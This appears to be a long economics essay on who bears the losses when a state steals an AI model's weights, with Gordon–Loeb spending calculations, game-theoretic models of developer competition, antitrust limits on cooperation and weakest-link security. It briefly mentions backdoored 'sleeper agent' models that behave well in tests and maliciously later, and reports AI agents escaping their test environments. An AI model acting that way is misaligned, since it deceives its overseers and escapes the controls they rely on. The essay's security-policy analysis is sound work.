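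Secrecy, on the other hand, can lead firms to spend too little. The Council of Economic Advisers cites an estimate that as many as 71% of compromises go undetected. When hackers broke into Google in 2010, they also got into 34 other large American companies, only one of which said so publicly. Managers who hear of few breaches may conclude that the danger is small and spend less than would be good even for their own firm. This underinvestment comes from ignorance rather than an externality, so the remedy is different. Making a firm liable for harm to others won't help much if it doesn't believe the harm will happen, but telling it about the attacks might. The American government can sometimes do this, and in 2013 it notified 3,000 companies that they had been hacked.

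## Who bears the loss when a state steals an AI model?

After a thief copies a model's weights, the developer can still run the model, sell access to it and train its successor. The losses come from what the thief does with the copy, and from how customers, investors and governments react if they find out.

The developer's own losses are mainly commercial. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece from about the spring of 2025, describes how Chinese companies could use a stolen American model to train smaller ones and offer comparable abilities at much lower prices. It compares this with the telecoms company Huawei, which the US Justice Department accused in 2020 of using stolen trade secrets to cut its research costs and gain an advantage over competitors. A developer may also lose customers who no longer trust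 it with their data, and investors who had paid for a technical lead it no longer has.

Other American developers would also lose sales to the cheap copy. Their losses are external to the victim, since the lost revenue doesn't appear in its accounts.

The losses that worry governments fall on people outside the company that built the model. The Cipher Brief argues that a stolen model could help Chinese hackers attack American infrastructure and find zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A thief can also remove the developer's safeguards. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in the 2024 essay Situational Awareness that a terrorist group or rogue state with the weights could use the model however it liked.

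Sabotage is separate from theft, but an intruder who can copy a model file may also be able to alter it. Researchers have built "sleeper agent" models that behave well in tests and maliciously later. If a state planted one in a system that a power company or an army relied on, that company or army would suffer first.

| Loss | Who bears it | When the developer feels it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales lost to a cheaper copy | The developer and its rivals | When someone sells the copy openly |
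| Trust of customers and investors | The developer | When the theft becomes known |
| Military or intelligence advantage | The home country and its allies | Rarely |
| National economic lead | Other companies and their workers | Partly, through its own sales |
| Attacks using a model without safeguards | The victims, in any country | When someone traces the attack back and sues or regulates |
| Later sabotage | Customers and the people who depend on them | When someone discovers it |

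### Quiet use

Suppose a foreign intelligence service steals a model and uses it only to look for flaws in the software that runs power grids. The developer loses no sale, because the service was never going to be a paying customer. The service has good reason to keep the theft secret. If the developer knew, it would close the hole that let the service in, and if the grid operators knew, they could use the same model to find and fix the flaws first. So customers keep buying, investors stay calm, and the developer may never learn of the theft, while the grid operators and the people they supply bear the risk.

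When a state uses a stolen model secretly, the theft costs the developer almost nothing, and the secrecy makes it more dangerous to everyone else. A copy sold openly hurts the developer badly but gives some outsiders a cheaper product. The thefts that do outsiders the most harm may therefore be among those that developers have the least commercial reason to prevent. Nevo's point about backdoors that stay dormant until a war also applies to plain copying.

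A state that uses a stolen model secretly could still cause the developer losses later. The state could pass the model to a domestic company, or a defector could reveal the theft. A government that buys from the developer might then cancel its contracts. Because these losses are uncertain and may come years later, they influence this year's security budget less than the threat of a rival selling a copy next month.

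### What the division does to a budget

The Gordon–Loeb formula shows how much the division of losses can matter. A hypothetical developer's existing protection leaves a 20% chance that a theft succeeds, so *v* is 0.2. If *a* is 0.01 per $1 million, an extra $100 million of security spending cuts that chance to 10%, and an extra $900 million cuts it to 2%. A theft would cost the developer $10 billion and everyone else $90 billion.

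With money in millions of dollars, *avL* is 0.01 × 0.2 × 10,000, or 20. The developer's best choice is to spend (√20 − 1) / 0.01, or about $347 million. Counting all $100 billion of losses raises *avL* to 200, which makes the social optimum about $1,314 million. The remaining chance of theft is 4.5% at the developer's choice and 1.4% at the social optimum.

This developer has already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on security and removed more than three quarters of the risk. Reaching the social optimum would cost another $967 million and reduce expected losses by about $3.1 billion, but the developer would save only about $306 million of that. The extra spending would leave it about $660 million worse off, with most of the benefit going to others.

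The result depends heavily on how much the developer itself stands to lose. In the table below, the loss to everyone else stays at $90 billion. The last column shows how much the developer and everyone else together would expect to save, after paying for the extra security, if the developer raised its security spending to the socially optimal level.

| Developer's own loss | Developer spends | Social optimum | Remaining chance of theft | Expected net saving |
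|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $0 | $1,245 million | 20% against 1.5% | $15.5 billion |
| $10 billion | $347 million | $1,314 million | 4.5% against 1.4% | $2.1 billion |
| $100 billion | $1,314 million | $1,849 million | 1.4% against 1.0% | $203 million |
| $1 trillion | $4,372 million | $4,569 million | 0.45% against 0.43% | $9 million |

The case in the top row resembles a quiet theft. If the developer itself stands to lose $500 million or less, it adds nothing to its existing protection, however much outsiders stand to lose.

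Between the second row and the third, the gap in spending falls by less than half, from $967 million to $535 million, but the waste it causes falls by nine tenths. This is because a developer that already spends over a billion dollars has bought the most useful protection in its own interest. In the bottom row, the developer still underinvests, but the waste is so small that it would hardly justify the cost of enforcing a rule against it.

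### Isn't a trillion dollars reason enough?

The bottom rows support the best objection to the market-failure case, which is that companies worth this much hardly need a government to make them guard their main asset. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed its shares on 19 November 2026. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), the company was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of the first day, or $1.8 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which counts shares it may still have to issue. OpenAI was reportedly seeking new money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

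The people who decide Anthropic's budget also have a personal stake. The seven founders together own about a tenth of the company, so a theft that wiped out $100 billion of its value would cost them about $10 billion. They hold a special share with just over half the votes on ordinary matters, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the company's stock-market filing.

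If Anthropic underspends on security, a lack of money isn't the reason. It held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026. Even the $1,849 million budget in the table would take only about 1.4% of the total.

CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned investors that hackers, including states and people working for them, might gain access to its models, and that spies might take jobs there under false identities. Companies going public routinely list every risk they can identify, so the warning shows that Anthropic recognizes a private loss, but not how large that loss would be.

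The security budget should depend on how far the company's value would fall after a theft, but the objection uses the value itself. On the fully diluted figure, a $10 billion loss is about 0.6% of Anthropic's value and a $100 billion loss is about 5.6%. Neither is an absurd guess. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported that the company was worth over $2 trillion at one point on its first day of trading, so its value fell by more than $100 billion within hours, even without a theft.

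Much of what investors paid for would survive a theft. Anthropic would still have about 5,300 employees, its customers, its cash and its contracts for computing power, which Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion. A thief with the weights gets none of these, and the stolen copy becomes outdated as the developer trains better models. The bottom row applies only if a single theft would destroy more than half of the company's value.

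Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is for its models to help build their own successors, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this plan fails. A thief who stole such a model would get a research tool as well as a product. That could increase Anthropic's own loss, but it would also increase the risk to outsiders, because the thief might use the model to develop weapons or better models of its own.

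The gap in the table narrows because outside losses stay at $90 billion while the developer's own loss grows. If both grow tenfold, to $100 billion for the developer and $900 billion for everyone else, the developer still spends $1,314 million but the social optimum rises to $4,372 million, so the shortfall more than triples. In this formula, as long as the developer spends anything extra, the remaining chance of theft exceeds the socially optimal chance by a factor of √((*L* + *E*) / *L*). When nine tenths of the loss falls on others, that factor is about 3.2 for a company of any size.

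A very valuable company also has less to lose if the thief uses the model quietly. Suppose an open theft would cost the developer $100 billion, a quiet one would cost it nothing, and nine in ten thefts would be quiet. The developer would then lose an average of $10 billion per theft. If outsiders still lose $90 billion on average, the developer is back in the second row.

The objection partly answers this, because whatever a developer spends to stop a competitor from selling its model also makes theft harder for an intelligence service. A company with a trillion dollars at stake will spend a lot on that, and is very unlikely to leave its weights unsecured. It is doubtful whether the company will spend enough on measures that only matter against a patient, well-funded state, such as vetting staff for foreign recruitment or checking hardware for tampering on its way to the data center, because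 much of the benefit goes to other people.

### Outside losses that change nothing

A developer may already make the choice that is best for everyone, like the house owner who bought the second chimney sweep unprompted. In *Externality*, Buchanan and Stubblebine (1962) separated the externalities that should change someone's behaviour from those that shouldn't. They called the first kind Pareto-relevant, meaning that the people affected could pay the decision-maker to act differently and leave both sides better off.

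The economics newsletter Knowledge Problem explains the idea with a keen gardener whose flowers delight the whole street. A neighbour offers the gardener $20. If the gardener plants more flowers, the externality was relevant. If the gardener has already planted so many that the $20 makes no difference, the payment just moves money from the neighbour to the gardener. The neighbour still enjoys the flowers in the second case, but there is no reason to subsidize the garden.

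In the formula above, every extra dollar buys a little more protection, so if the developer spends anything, a loss to outsiders always justifies spending at least slightly more. In practice, security improvements often require large increments of spending. Suppose a developer can pay $1 billion to cut the chance of theft from 4% to 2%, and then another $5 billion to cut it from 2% to 1%.

Suppose a developer would lose $100 billion if a state stole its AI model, and others would lose $90 billion. The developer buys a first security measure because it reduces the developer's expected loss by $2 billion, which is more than the measure's price. It refuses a second measure, which would reduce that loss by only $1 billion more. Counting the losses to others raises the second measure's benefit to $1.9 billion, still far below its price, so the developer is right to refuse it. If the developer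 would lose only $10 billion, it would refuse the first measure too, although that measure would reduce everyone's combined expected loss by $2 billion. In this case the $90 billion is Pareto-relevant, because counting it would justify a measure that the developer refuses.

In this example, the $5 billion piece becomes worthwhile for the developer with $100 billion at stake once outside losses pass $400 billion, which is one reason the size of those losses matters so much.

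Buchanan drew a more optimistic conclusion from this than most economists would. According to Marciano (2010), in *Why markets do not fail. Buchanan on voluntary cooperation and externalities*, he believed that people are generally ready to pay for the effects of what they do and consume, which leaves room for private deals instead of government action. The economist Richard Musgrave had already called a similar theory highly unrealistic because governments everywhere have to force people to pay taxes.

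Musgrave's doubt seems the stronger one for stolen models. A theft would harm millions of people in many countries, most of whom don't know they are at risk, so they can't jointly pay a developer to improve its security. A government can pay on their behalf, but it would be spending taxpayers' money, and the deal would no longer be private.

### What officials and experts say is at stake

Helen Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. In April 2026 she told a Senate hearing on Chinese theft of American technology that models are the "crown jewels" of the companies that make them. She explained that a thief would get a model's abilities without the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it, and could modify the model or build on it (Toner,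 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

That sum is what the thief saves, and it doesn't measure what the victims lose. The developer has already spent the money and still has the model. If the thief uses the copy to break into a power grid, the damage doesn't depend on what the model cost to train.

Toner also argued that poor security at AI companies harms national security more than it would in a typical industry, and that the harm grows as the technology becomes more strategically important. Toner urged Congress to press the companies to make security a high priority. The testimony supports the view that outsiders have a lot to lose, but it gives no dollar figure for their losses. The thefts Toner listed don't provide one either. They involved OpenAI's internal discussions of its methods, Google's chip designs and other confidential files, and data from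 a company that supplies training material to AI developers, but no frontier model's weights.

The largest number in this debate is an FBI estimate, cited by The Cipher Brief, that Chinese intellectual property theft and corporate espionage cost American companies nearly $600 billion a year. It is easy to misuse because it covers every industry, and AI models account for an unknown part of it. It also includes the victims' own losses, whereas the market-failure case is about losses that the victims don't bear.

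Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay described the largest potential losses. He acknowledged that stealing GPT-4 wouldn't help China much, but he worried about the theft of a future model that could do AI research by itself. China could then catch up at once, he argued, and both countries would race on with no time for safety. He thought the United States would have time for caution if it led by a year or two, but not if it led by only a month or two. If he is right, a theft could cause enormous losses for nearly everyone, but he was making a forecast about systems that nobody had built.

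How much a thief gains also depends on how far behind it was. Toner warned against assuming that Chinese progress rests only on theft, because Chinese researchers are innovative. The Cipher Brief reported expert estimates that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven to ten months in 2025. With that gap, a theft would erase less than a year of the United States' lead, and perhaps less if distillation or open models would have closed part of the gap anyway. Losing a few months' lead could matter very little in peacetime but a great deal in a war.

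None of Toner, Nevo, Aschenbrenner or The Cipher Brief estimates the loss to people outside the company when a model is stolen. Nevo says that companies bear only a fraction of the harm, but doesn't say how large a fraction. The worked example assumes a tenth. Home Depot bore a much larger share of the loss from its breach, about two fifths on the available figures.

Even without an estimate of the outside loss, we can calculate how large it would have to be for the socially optimal security spending to be twice what the developer spends. If the hypothetical developer's own loss is $10 billion, the outside loss would have to be about $22 billion. If its own loss is $100 billion, the outside loss would have to be about $272 billion. Someone who expects stolen models to help with ordinary espionage may doubt that the outside loss would reach $272 billion, while someone who shares Aschenbrenner's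 fears will expect it to be far larger.

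## Does competition hold security spending down?

The calculations so far assume that each developer has no rivals. Suppose instead that two developers are training similar models, and each is considering a security programme that would delay its work by a month or two. The programme would save a developer $3 billion in expected losses from theft and cost it $1 billion, so if both adopt it, each is $2 billion better off. If only one adopts it, some of its customers leave for the faster company.

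The table gives developer A's payoff in billions of dollars, and B's payoffs mirror A's. In the prisoner's dilemma, the slower company loses $4 billion of business to the faster one. In the coordination game, the slower company loses $3 billion of business but the faster one gains only $1 billion, perhaps because it lacks the chips to serve all of those customers and the rest go to a third company.

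| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| Both secure their models | 2 | 2 |
| A races, B secures | 4 | 1 |
| Both race | 0 | 0 |
| A secures, B races | −2 | −1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, developer A does better by racing, whatever B does: it gets 4 instead of 2 if B secures its model, and 0 instead of −2 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 0, although each would get 2 if both secured their models. Promises don't help, because even a developer that fully trusts its rival to slow down gains by racing.

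In the coordination game, A wants to do whatever B does, so A should secure its model if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. The companies can therefore solve the problem by assuring each other that their models are secure, for example by letting an inspector tell each company what the other has done.

The two games differ in whether the faster company gains more or less than $2 billion, the net value of the programme. If it gains less, and the slower company would also lose less than $2 billion, there is no problem to solve, because each company is better off securing its model whatever its rival does.

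Even in the prisoner's dilemma, companies can cooperate if racing carries a penalty of more than $2 billion or if the game is repeated. In a repeated game, a developer that races gains an extra $2 billion at once, but if its rival then races too, it forgoes $2 billion in every later round. The threat of retaliation works only if each company can see how well the other protects its models, which is hard from outside. It also fails if leaders believe that the first company to build a sufficiently powerful system will win everything, because they then expect no later rounds.

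### Why the main cost is speed

How much security slows real developers down largely determines which game they are playing. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025), Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues that spending on equipment and security staff is the smaller part of the burden. He points out that if fewer employees can reach the weights, fewer can contribute to some of the work. Dividing research into sealed compartments also means fewer people look at each problem. Employees complain even about company phones, and a ban on electronics in the office would annoy them far more.

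A hypothetical AI company with $60 billion in annual sales would spend $250 million a year to employ 500 security engineers at $500,000 each. If releasing products later reduced its sales by 5%, it would lose $3 billion, twelve times what it pays the engineers.

When Brundage wrote, no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. A measure that halved the pace of research, or drove researchers to a competitor, would have been untenable. Most measures do much less harm than that, but adopting all of them at once would be very disruptive, so companies tighten security gradually and go as far as they think they can. Brundage expected this to be too little to stop a sophisticated state.

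Delay also hurts a firm sooner and more surely than a breach, which the public may never hear about. Portfolio's *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára* (2024), a Hungarian report, describes a hack of OpenAI. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023 but didn't tell the public, because the intruder had taken no customer or partner data. They didn't tell the FBI either, because they believed the intruder had no ties to a foreign government.

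Under the Gordon–Loeb formula, the developer in the earlier example, with $10 billion of its own at stake, would spend about $347 million on security if the purchase price were the only cost. If each dollar spent on security also lost the developer three dollars in sales to rivals, it would spend about $124 million, and the remaining chance of theft would be 8.9% instead of 4.5%.

If all its rivals took the same measures, the developer would keep its sales and return to spending $347 million, still far below the social optimum of $1,314 million. A perfect agreement among developers would remove the effect of competition, but it wouldn't account for the harm a theft would do to people outside the agreement.

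Some protections slow research more than others. Brundage notes that almost nobody, including the companies' own researchers, needs direct access to the weights, since people can use a model without being able to copy it. Researchers do have to discuss their methods, however, and Brundage suspects that protecting a large share of them would be too burdensome. Competition should therefore weaken the protection of algorithmic secrets more than that of weights.

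### What OpenAI's staff reported

The complaints from inside OpenAI fit that pattern. In November 2026 Reuters reported, in a story carried by The Indian Express, that employees had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. According to five people familiar with the matter, staff took these concerns to top executives and the board, and some came away thinking managers cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

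They mostly described exposed research. Anyone with access to OpenAI's main code repository could see details of projects unrelated to their own work, and the company had kept much of its research documentation on outside services, GitHub and Slack. In 2023 Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with some board members. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote on X that with competition so tense, AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

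OpenAI replied that it is one of the world's most targeted organizations and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main repository doesn't contain the model weights. It also said it now reviews the security of its internal tools regularly. One of Reuters' sources described a large transfer of engineers to security work in August 2026.

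The New York Times had published a similar account in September, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026). It describes emails in which two employees warned executives that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to keep the models' release on schedule. This is the most direct evidence that a deadline took priority over a precaution, and the reporters saw messages instead of relying only on people's memories. But the warnings were mainly about what the models might do in testing, and less about theft. An OpenAI spokesman said that the company takes such reports seriously and had slowed some AI development.

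Staff are well placed to know that warnings reached company leaders, what reasons managers gave, and who could open which files. OpenAI disputes the significance of the main code store, but not that it exists. Staff are less able to judge whether a measure that managers refused would have been worth its cost. Someone who worries about security sees the weaknesses every day but may never see the sales forecast. People who feel ignored are also more likely to call a reporter, and readers can't check whether anonymous sources have a grievance or are repeating one another's accounts. DePue used his own name, but he was inferring his leaders' motives.

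Even if accurate, these accounts don't show that rivals caused the problem. A company with no competitors might also rush a product to please investors. Some of OpenAI's lapses had little to do with speed. Frenkel and colleagues report that OpenAI paid $6,500 to researchers from the security firm Hacktron, who had found a way into its systems, and $500 to a group that found a flaw exposing users' private chats on compromised devices. Bigger rewards would have taken almost no research time, so ordinary inattention explains the small ones better than competition does. In November OpenAI announced rewards of up to $172,000 for exceptional findings, in a post reproduced in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*.

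OpenAI has also slowed down when it had to. In September 2026 it paused training of its most advanced models and held back a new one, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its AI agents had escaped their test environments. That counts against a literal reading of DePue's claim. But those incidents were public and had drawn in government officials, which put pressure on OpenAI that a foreign intelligence service quietly copying a model would not.

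### When competition raises spending

Tsoy's October 2026 paper shows how competition can also push spending up. It considers competing businesses, such as travel agencies, whose chatbots all run on one supplier's model. The supplier first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each business over its fee. Each business can add its own safety spending before competing for customers. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice, the business bears the consequences, and the supplier loses nothing directly.

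An agency whose chatbot makes fewer costly mistakes can take business from the others. Suppose an improvement would be worth $5 million to one agency, including $2 million taken from its rivals. The agency would pay up to $5 million for it, though the agencies as a group would gain only $3 million. This is why the businesses in Tsoy's model generally spend more than is best for them as a group.

The supplier has the opposite problem because, with a flat subscription fee, it collects only a share of its customers' savings, and that share depends on its bargaining power. If the share is half, an improvement that saves customers $10 million brings the supplier $5 million, so it won't spend $6 million on the improvement. The customers would gain by paying for it together, but each negotiates alone. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem. It arises between a supplier and its customers, not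 from a race between suppliers.

Competition makes the agencies in Tsoy's model spend more on protection and the developers in the two-firm game spend less. The results differ because Tsoy assumes that safety spending makes a model cheaper to use and never less useful, whereas security can delay a model's release. Competition raises spending on protection that customers will pay for, but lowers it when they notice the protection only as a delay.

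A bank that feeds its records into a model has good reason to choose the more secure supplier. It has much less reason to pay for protecting the model's weights, because the model still works for the bank after a foreign state has copied it. Some defences protect both the records and the weights, so customers' demand for data security also leads firms to protect the weights to some extent. It probably does little to encourage measures that protect only the weights.

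The paper settles little beyond that. The accidents in Tsoy's model become rarer as companies collect more safety data, whereas a thief looks for a way around each new defence. In an appendix, adding suppliers lowers fees without changing spending on safety. But this doesn't answer Nevo's argument about competition, because those suppliers don't race to release a better AI model first.

### Cooperation, and the law on it

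Developers can escape the prisoner's dilemma above without promising each other anything. If better tools cut the business that a slower company loses to its rival from $4 billion to less than $2 billion, each company would secure its model whatever the other did. Brundage wants governments, philanthropists and companies to share the cost of such tools. One such tool is confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data protected even from someone who controls the machine around it, though in 2025 it didn't yet work for the largest models. Another is a set of free, well-documented designs for systems that let employees use and adjust a model but not copy it.

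The companies can already work together through the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the three companies had also been working together directly for several weeks by mid-September 2026. According to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026), OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, announced this work but gave no details, so it isn't known whether it includes protection against theft.

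American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to limit competition, restricts some kinds of this cooperation more than others. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) stated that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that this covers threat signatures and defensive measures, but not output or business plans. Talks about release dates, training budgets or technical standards may carry more antitrust risk. A 2015 law gives companies further protection when they share threat data, but it has lapsed twice, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Its latest extension ends on 11 December 2026, though MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber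 Sharing Law Extension* describes a House bill that would extend it to 2035.

The cooperation with the least legal risk also does the least to solve the prisoner's dilemma. If two companies share warnings, both become harder to steal from, but each still gains by racing the other. A binding promise that neither will release a model until both have secured theirs would remove that gain, but a court could see it as an agreement between competitors to restrict output.

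In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down together, and competitors' executives publicly supported the idea. Within a week, AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging an unlawful agreement, as The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) recounts. Amodei had suggested that the government consider an antitrust exemption for cooperation on safety, but Lehane thought none was necessary. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it could protect the leading companies from newcomers.

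Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One thought a standard-setting organization could deal with safety under existing law. Another doubted that the law allows agencies to weigh safety benefits against harm to competition. A common standard for securing model weights that each developer meets on its own schedule would probably be easier to defend than a joint delay.

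Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge such a plan. Lent and Schwartz (2026), in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*, note that the department reopened this service in July 2026 and a month later withdrew a letter issued in 1987. The department can therefore withdraw its assurances, and they don't stop customers from suing.

### Promises that depend on rivals

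A developer can also announce that it will adopt costly protections if its rivals do. That is less risky than acting alone, and in the coordination game it may be enough. But if every company promises to secure its models only when the others do, they can all keep their promises without adopting any protections. One company has to go first, or the promises need a trigger, as when a treaty takes effect once enough countries have signed. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company would also be tempted to claim that it had complied and then race ahead without the protections.

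Outside inspection would make such promises more credible. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes Amodei's first proposal as placing independent evaluators inside AI companies with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI also intended to bring in outside evaluators. Each company can do this without an agreement on release timing. If the evaluators also examined defences against theft and published a general verdict, rivals would know whether the protection they were matching was real.

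### Could better security make the race worse?

Some people worry that security could intensify the race between countries, because a lead that nobody can steal is worth more. Suppose two governments each value being the only one with a very powerful model at 100, sharing it at 50, and having none at 0. If the loser has an 80% chance of stealing the winner's model, the winner can expect 60 and the loser 40, so winning is worth 20 more than losing. If security cuts the chance of theft to 20%, the winner can expect 90 and the loser 10. Winning is then worth 80 more than losing, so both governments have more reason to hurry.

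If Aschenbrenner is right that a long lead leaves time for caution, good security raises the stakes while the race is close but also lets the leader slow down once it is clearly ahead. Which effect is larger depends on how close the race is and whether the leader would use its lead to be careful. A government that regards AI as decisive may already be going as fast as it can, in which case higher stakes would change little.

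This worry applies only to measures strong enough to keep a state out, since weaker ones barely change a government's chance of getting the model. If it is right, security harms outsiders by speeding up the race, and that harm enters *E* as a negative term. This would lower the socially optimal level of spending, but developers would be spending too much only if the harm from a faster race outweighed all the harm a theft would do to people outside the company.

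## Does the least secure developer set the protection of all?

A state that wants a capable model and doesn't care whose it is can steal one from whichever developer has the weakest security. One careless developer may therefore undo much of the benefit of other developers' security spending.

Suppose three developers have equally capable models. An attack has a 5% chance of succeeding against each of the two developers with strong security and a 40% chance against the one with weak security. The table gives the chance that the attacker gets at least one model. The middle column assumes that the attacker tries all three and that the attempts are independent.

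| Security | Attacker tries all three | Attacker tries only the easiest |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 46% | 40% |
| Both strong developers halve their risk | 43% | 40% |
| Both strong developers eliminate their risk | 40% | 40% |
| The weak developer halves its risk | 28% | 20% |
| The weak developer matches the strong ones | 14% | 5% |

The 46% comes from the chance that all three defences hold, which is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.6, or about 54%.

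Improving the weak developer's security is probably cheaper too. Suppose all three started with a 40% risk and the Gordon–Loeb formula applies, with *a* at 0.01 per $1 million. Each strong developer has already spent $700 million and would need another $800 million to halve its risk again. The weak developer has spent nothing and could halve its risk for $100 million. So $1.6 billion spent by the strong developers would lower the chance of a theft by about 3 percentage points, while $100 million spent by the weak one would lower it by about 18.

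### Why would the weak developer stay weak?

A public good is something that benefits everyone in a group, whether or not they helped to pay for it. Economists usually assumed that people's contributions to a public good simply add up. The economist Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, considered other possibilities, which Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, later applied to computer systems. Varian illustrates them with the defences of a city:

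- **Total effort:** the strength of the wall depends on the builders' combined work.
- **Weakest link:** the enemy comes in where the wall is lowest, so only the lowest point counts.
- **Best shot:** the city has several walls, and only the highest one counts.

Hirshleifer found that underprovision is milder when protection depends on the weakest link than when contributions add up, although people often cite the weakest link as a reason to expect too little protection. Nobody can rely on a neighbour's effort if the enemy will come through their own gap. Free riding is worst in the best-shot case, where one person's effort makes everyone else's unnecessary. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this in experiments with people, and the results strongly confirmed it.

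A group can build too little protection when its members differ. Suppose three families each maintain a stretch of the wall. Raising the lowest point to one metre is worth $500 to each family, and raising it to two metres is worth another $300. Two families can build for $100 a metre, but the third has to build across a marsh and pays $400 a metre. The marsh family stops at one metre because a second would cost it more than the $300 it would gain. The other two also stop there, since extra height on their stretches would keep nobody out. But a second metre all the way round would cost $600 in total and be worth $900 to the three families together.

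If building cost every family $200 a metre, a full metre would still cost $600, but each family would be willing to build two metres if the others did, which is also the best height for the group. Varian proves that, in general, identical members of a weakest-link group don't underinvest, provided they settle on the best outcome that no member would want to change on its own. When members differ, the one with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level for everybody. A larger group is more likely to include a very reluctant member, so weakest-link systems tend to become less reliable as they grow.

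These results include only the members' own losses. If the wall also protected villages that paid nothing towards it, even identical families would build too little.

The weak developer could be in the marsh family's position. Suppose a thief would sell any stolen model cheaply, so that all three developers lose business whichever model is stolen. Each strong developer would lose $10 billion, but the weak one has few customers and would lose only $500 million. Spending $100 million to halve its risk of theft would reduce the weak developer's expected loss by about $90 million, so it refuses. That spending would also have reduced each strong developer's expected loss by about $1.8 billion.

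A strong developer would therefore gain by paying all $100 million itself. Halving its own risk would cost $800 million and save it only about $140 million. It might still hesitate to finance a competitor, especially if it couldn't check how the money was spent. Each strong developer would also prefer the other to pay. Free security tools like those Brundage proposes avoid part of this problem, because a developer can use them without receiving money from a rival.

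Making the careless party pay compensation isn't a reliable solution. Varian points out that a member who expects full compensation for any failure has no reason to maintain its own part of the defence. A negligence rule works better in the weakest-link case. Under this rule, a court sets a standard of care, and only those who fall below it have to pay.

### How one firm's weakness changes another's budget

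Airlines face a version of this problem. An airline that screens its own passengers' luggage can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from a less careful airline. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) found that identical firms in this position often face a coordination game like the one between the two developers, in which either all of them invest in protection or none does.

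*You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extended the analysis to firms that differ from one another. One firm's carelessness discourages others from investing in security because a firm can be ruined only once. The more likely it is to be ruined by another firm's failure, the less its own precautions are worth.

In their computer-network example, two computers each have a 10% chance of letting in a virus and a third has a 50% chance. A virus that gets into one spreads to all of them. If the amounts are in dollars, an infection costs each owner $1,000, and protection that removes a computer's own risk costs $85. When no one else has protection, the owner of one of the safer computers benefits from buying it only if neither of the other two lets in a virus, which has a 45% chance. Protection is therefore worth 0.1 × 0.45 × $1,000, or $45, which is less than its price, so the owner doesn't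 buy it.

If the owner of the riskiest computer buys protection for an outside reason, such as a new rule, the 45% rises to 90%. Protection is now worth $90 to each of the other two owners, so both buy it. Heal and Kunreuther call this tipping. They also describe cascades, in which firms follow one at a time. If protection cost one of those two owners $95, that owner would wait until the other had bought it and protection was worth $100.

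The theft of one developer's weights can hurt other developers commercially, even though the stolen weights don't spread from one developer's computers to another's. In the three-developer example, a strong developer's security determines whether any model is stolen only if the attacker fails against the other two, which has a 57% chance. If the weak developer halved its risk, that chance would rise to 76%, making the strong developer's security about a third more valuable to it. This could change a decision that was already close, but the effect is much smaller than the doubling in the computer network.

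A strong developer that spends less on security because a rival is weak isn't necessarily making a mistake from society's point of view. If outsiders suffer the same harm whichever model is stolen, the rival's weakness also makes the strong developer's precautions worth 43% less to them. The weak developer's underinvestment does the most harm.

Developers have applied similar reasoning to their own commitments. AI Lab Watch, a site that follows AI companies' safety practices, quotes clauses from earlier OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic policies that let each company's safeguards depend on what other developers did. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its safeguards if another developer went ahead without equivalent ones, because the extra risk attributable to Anthropic would be small.

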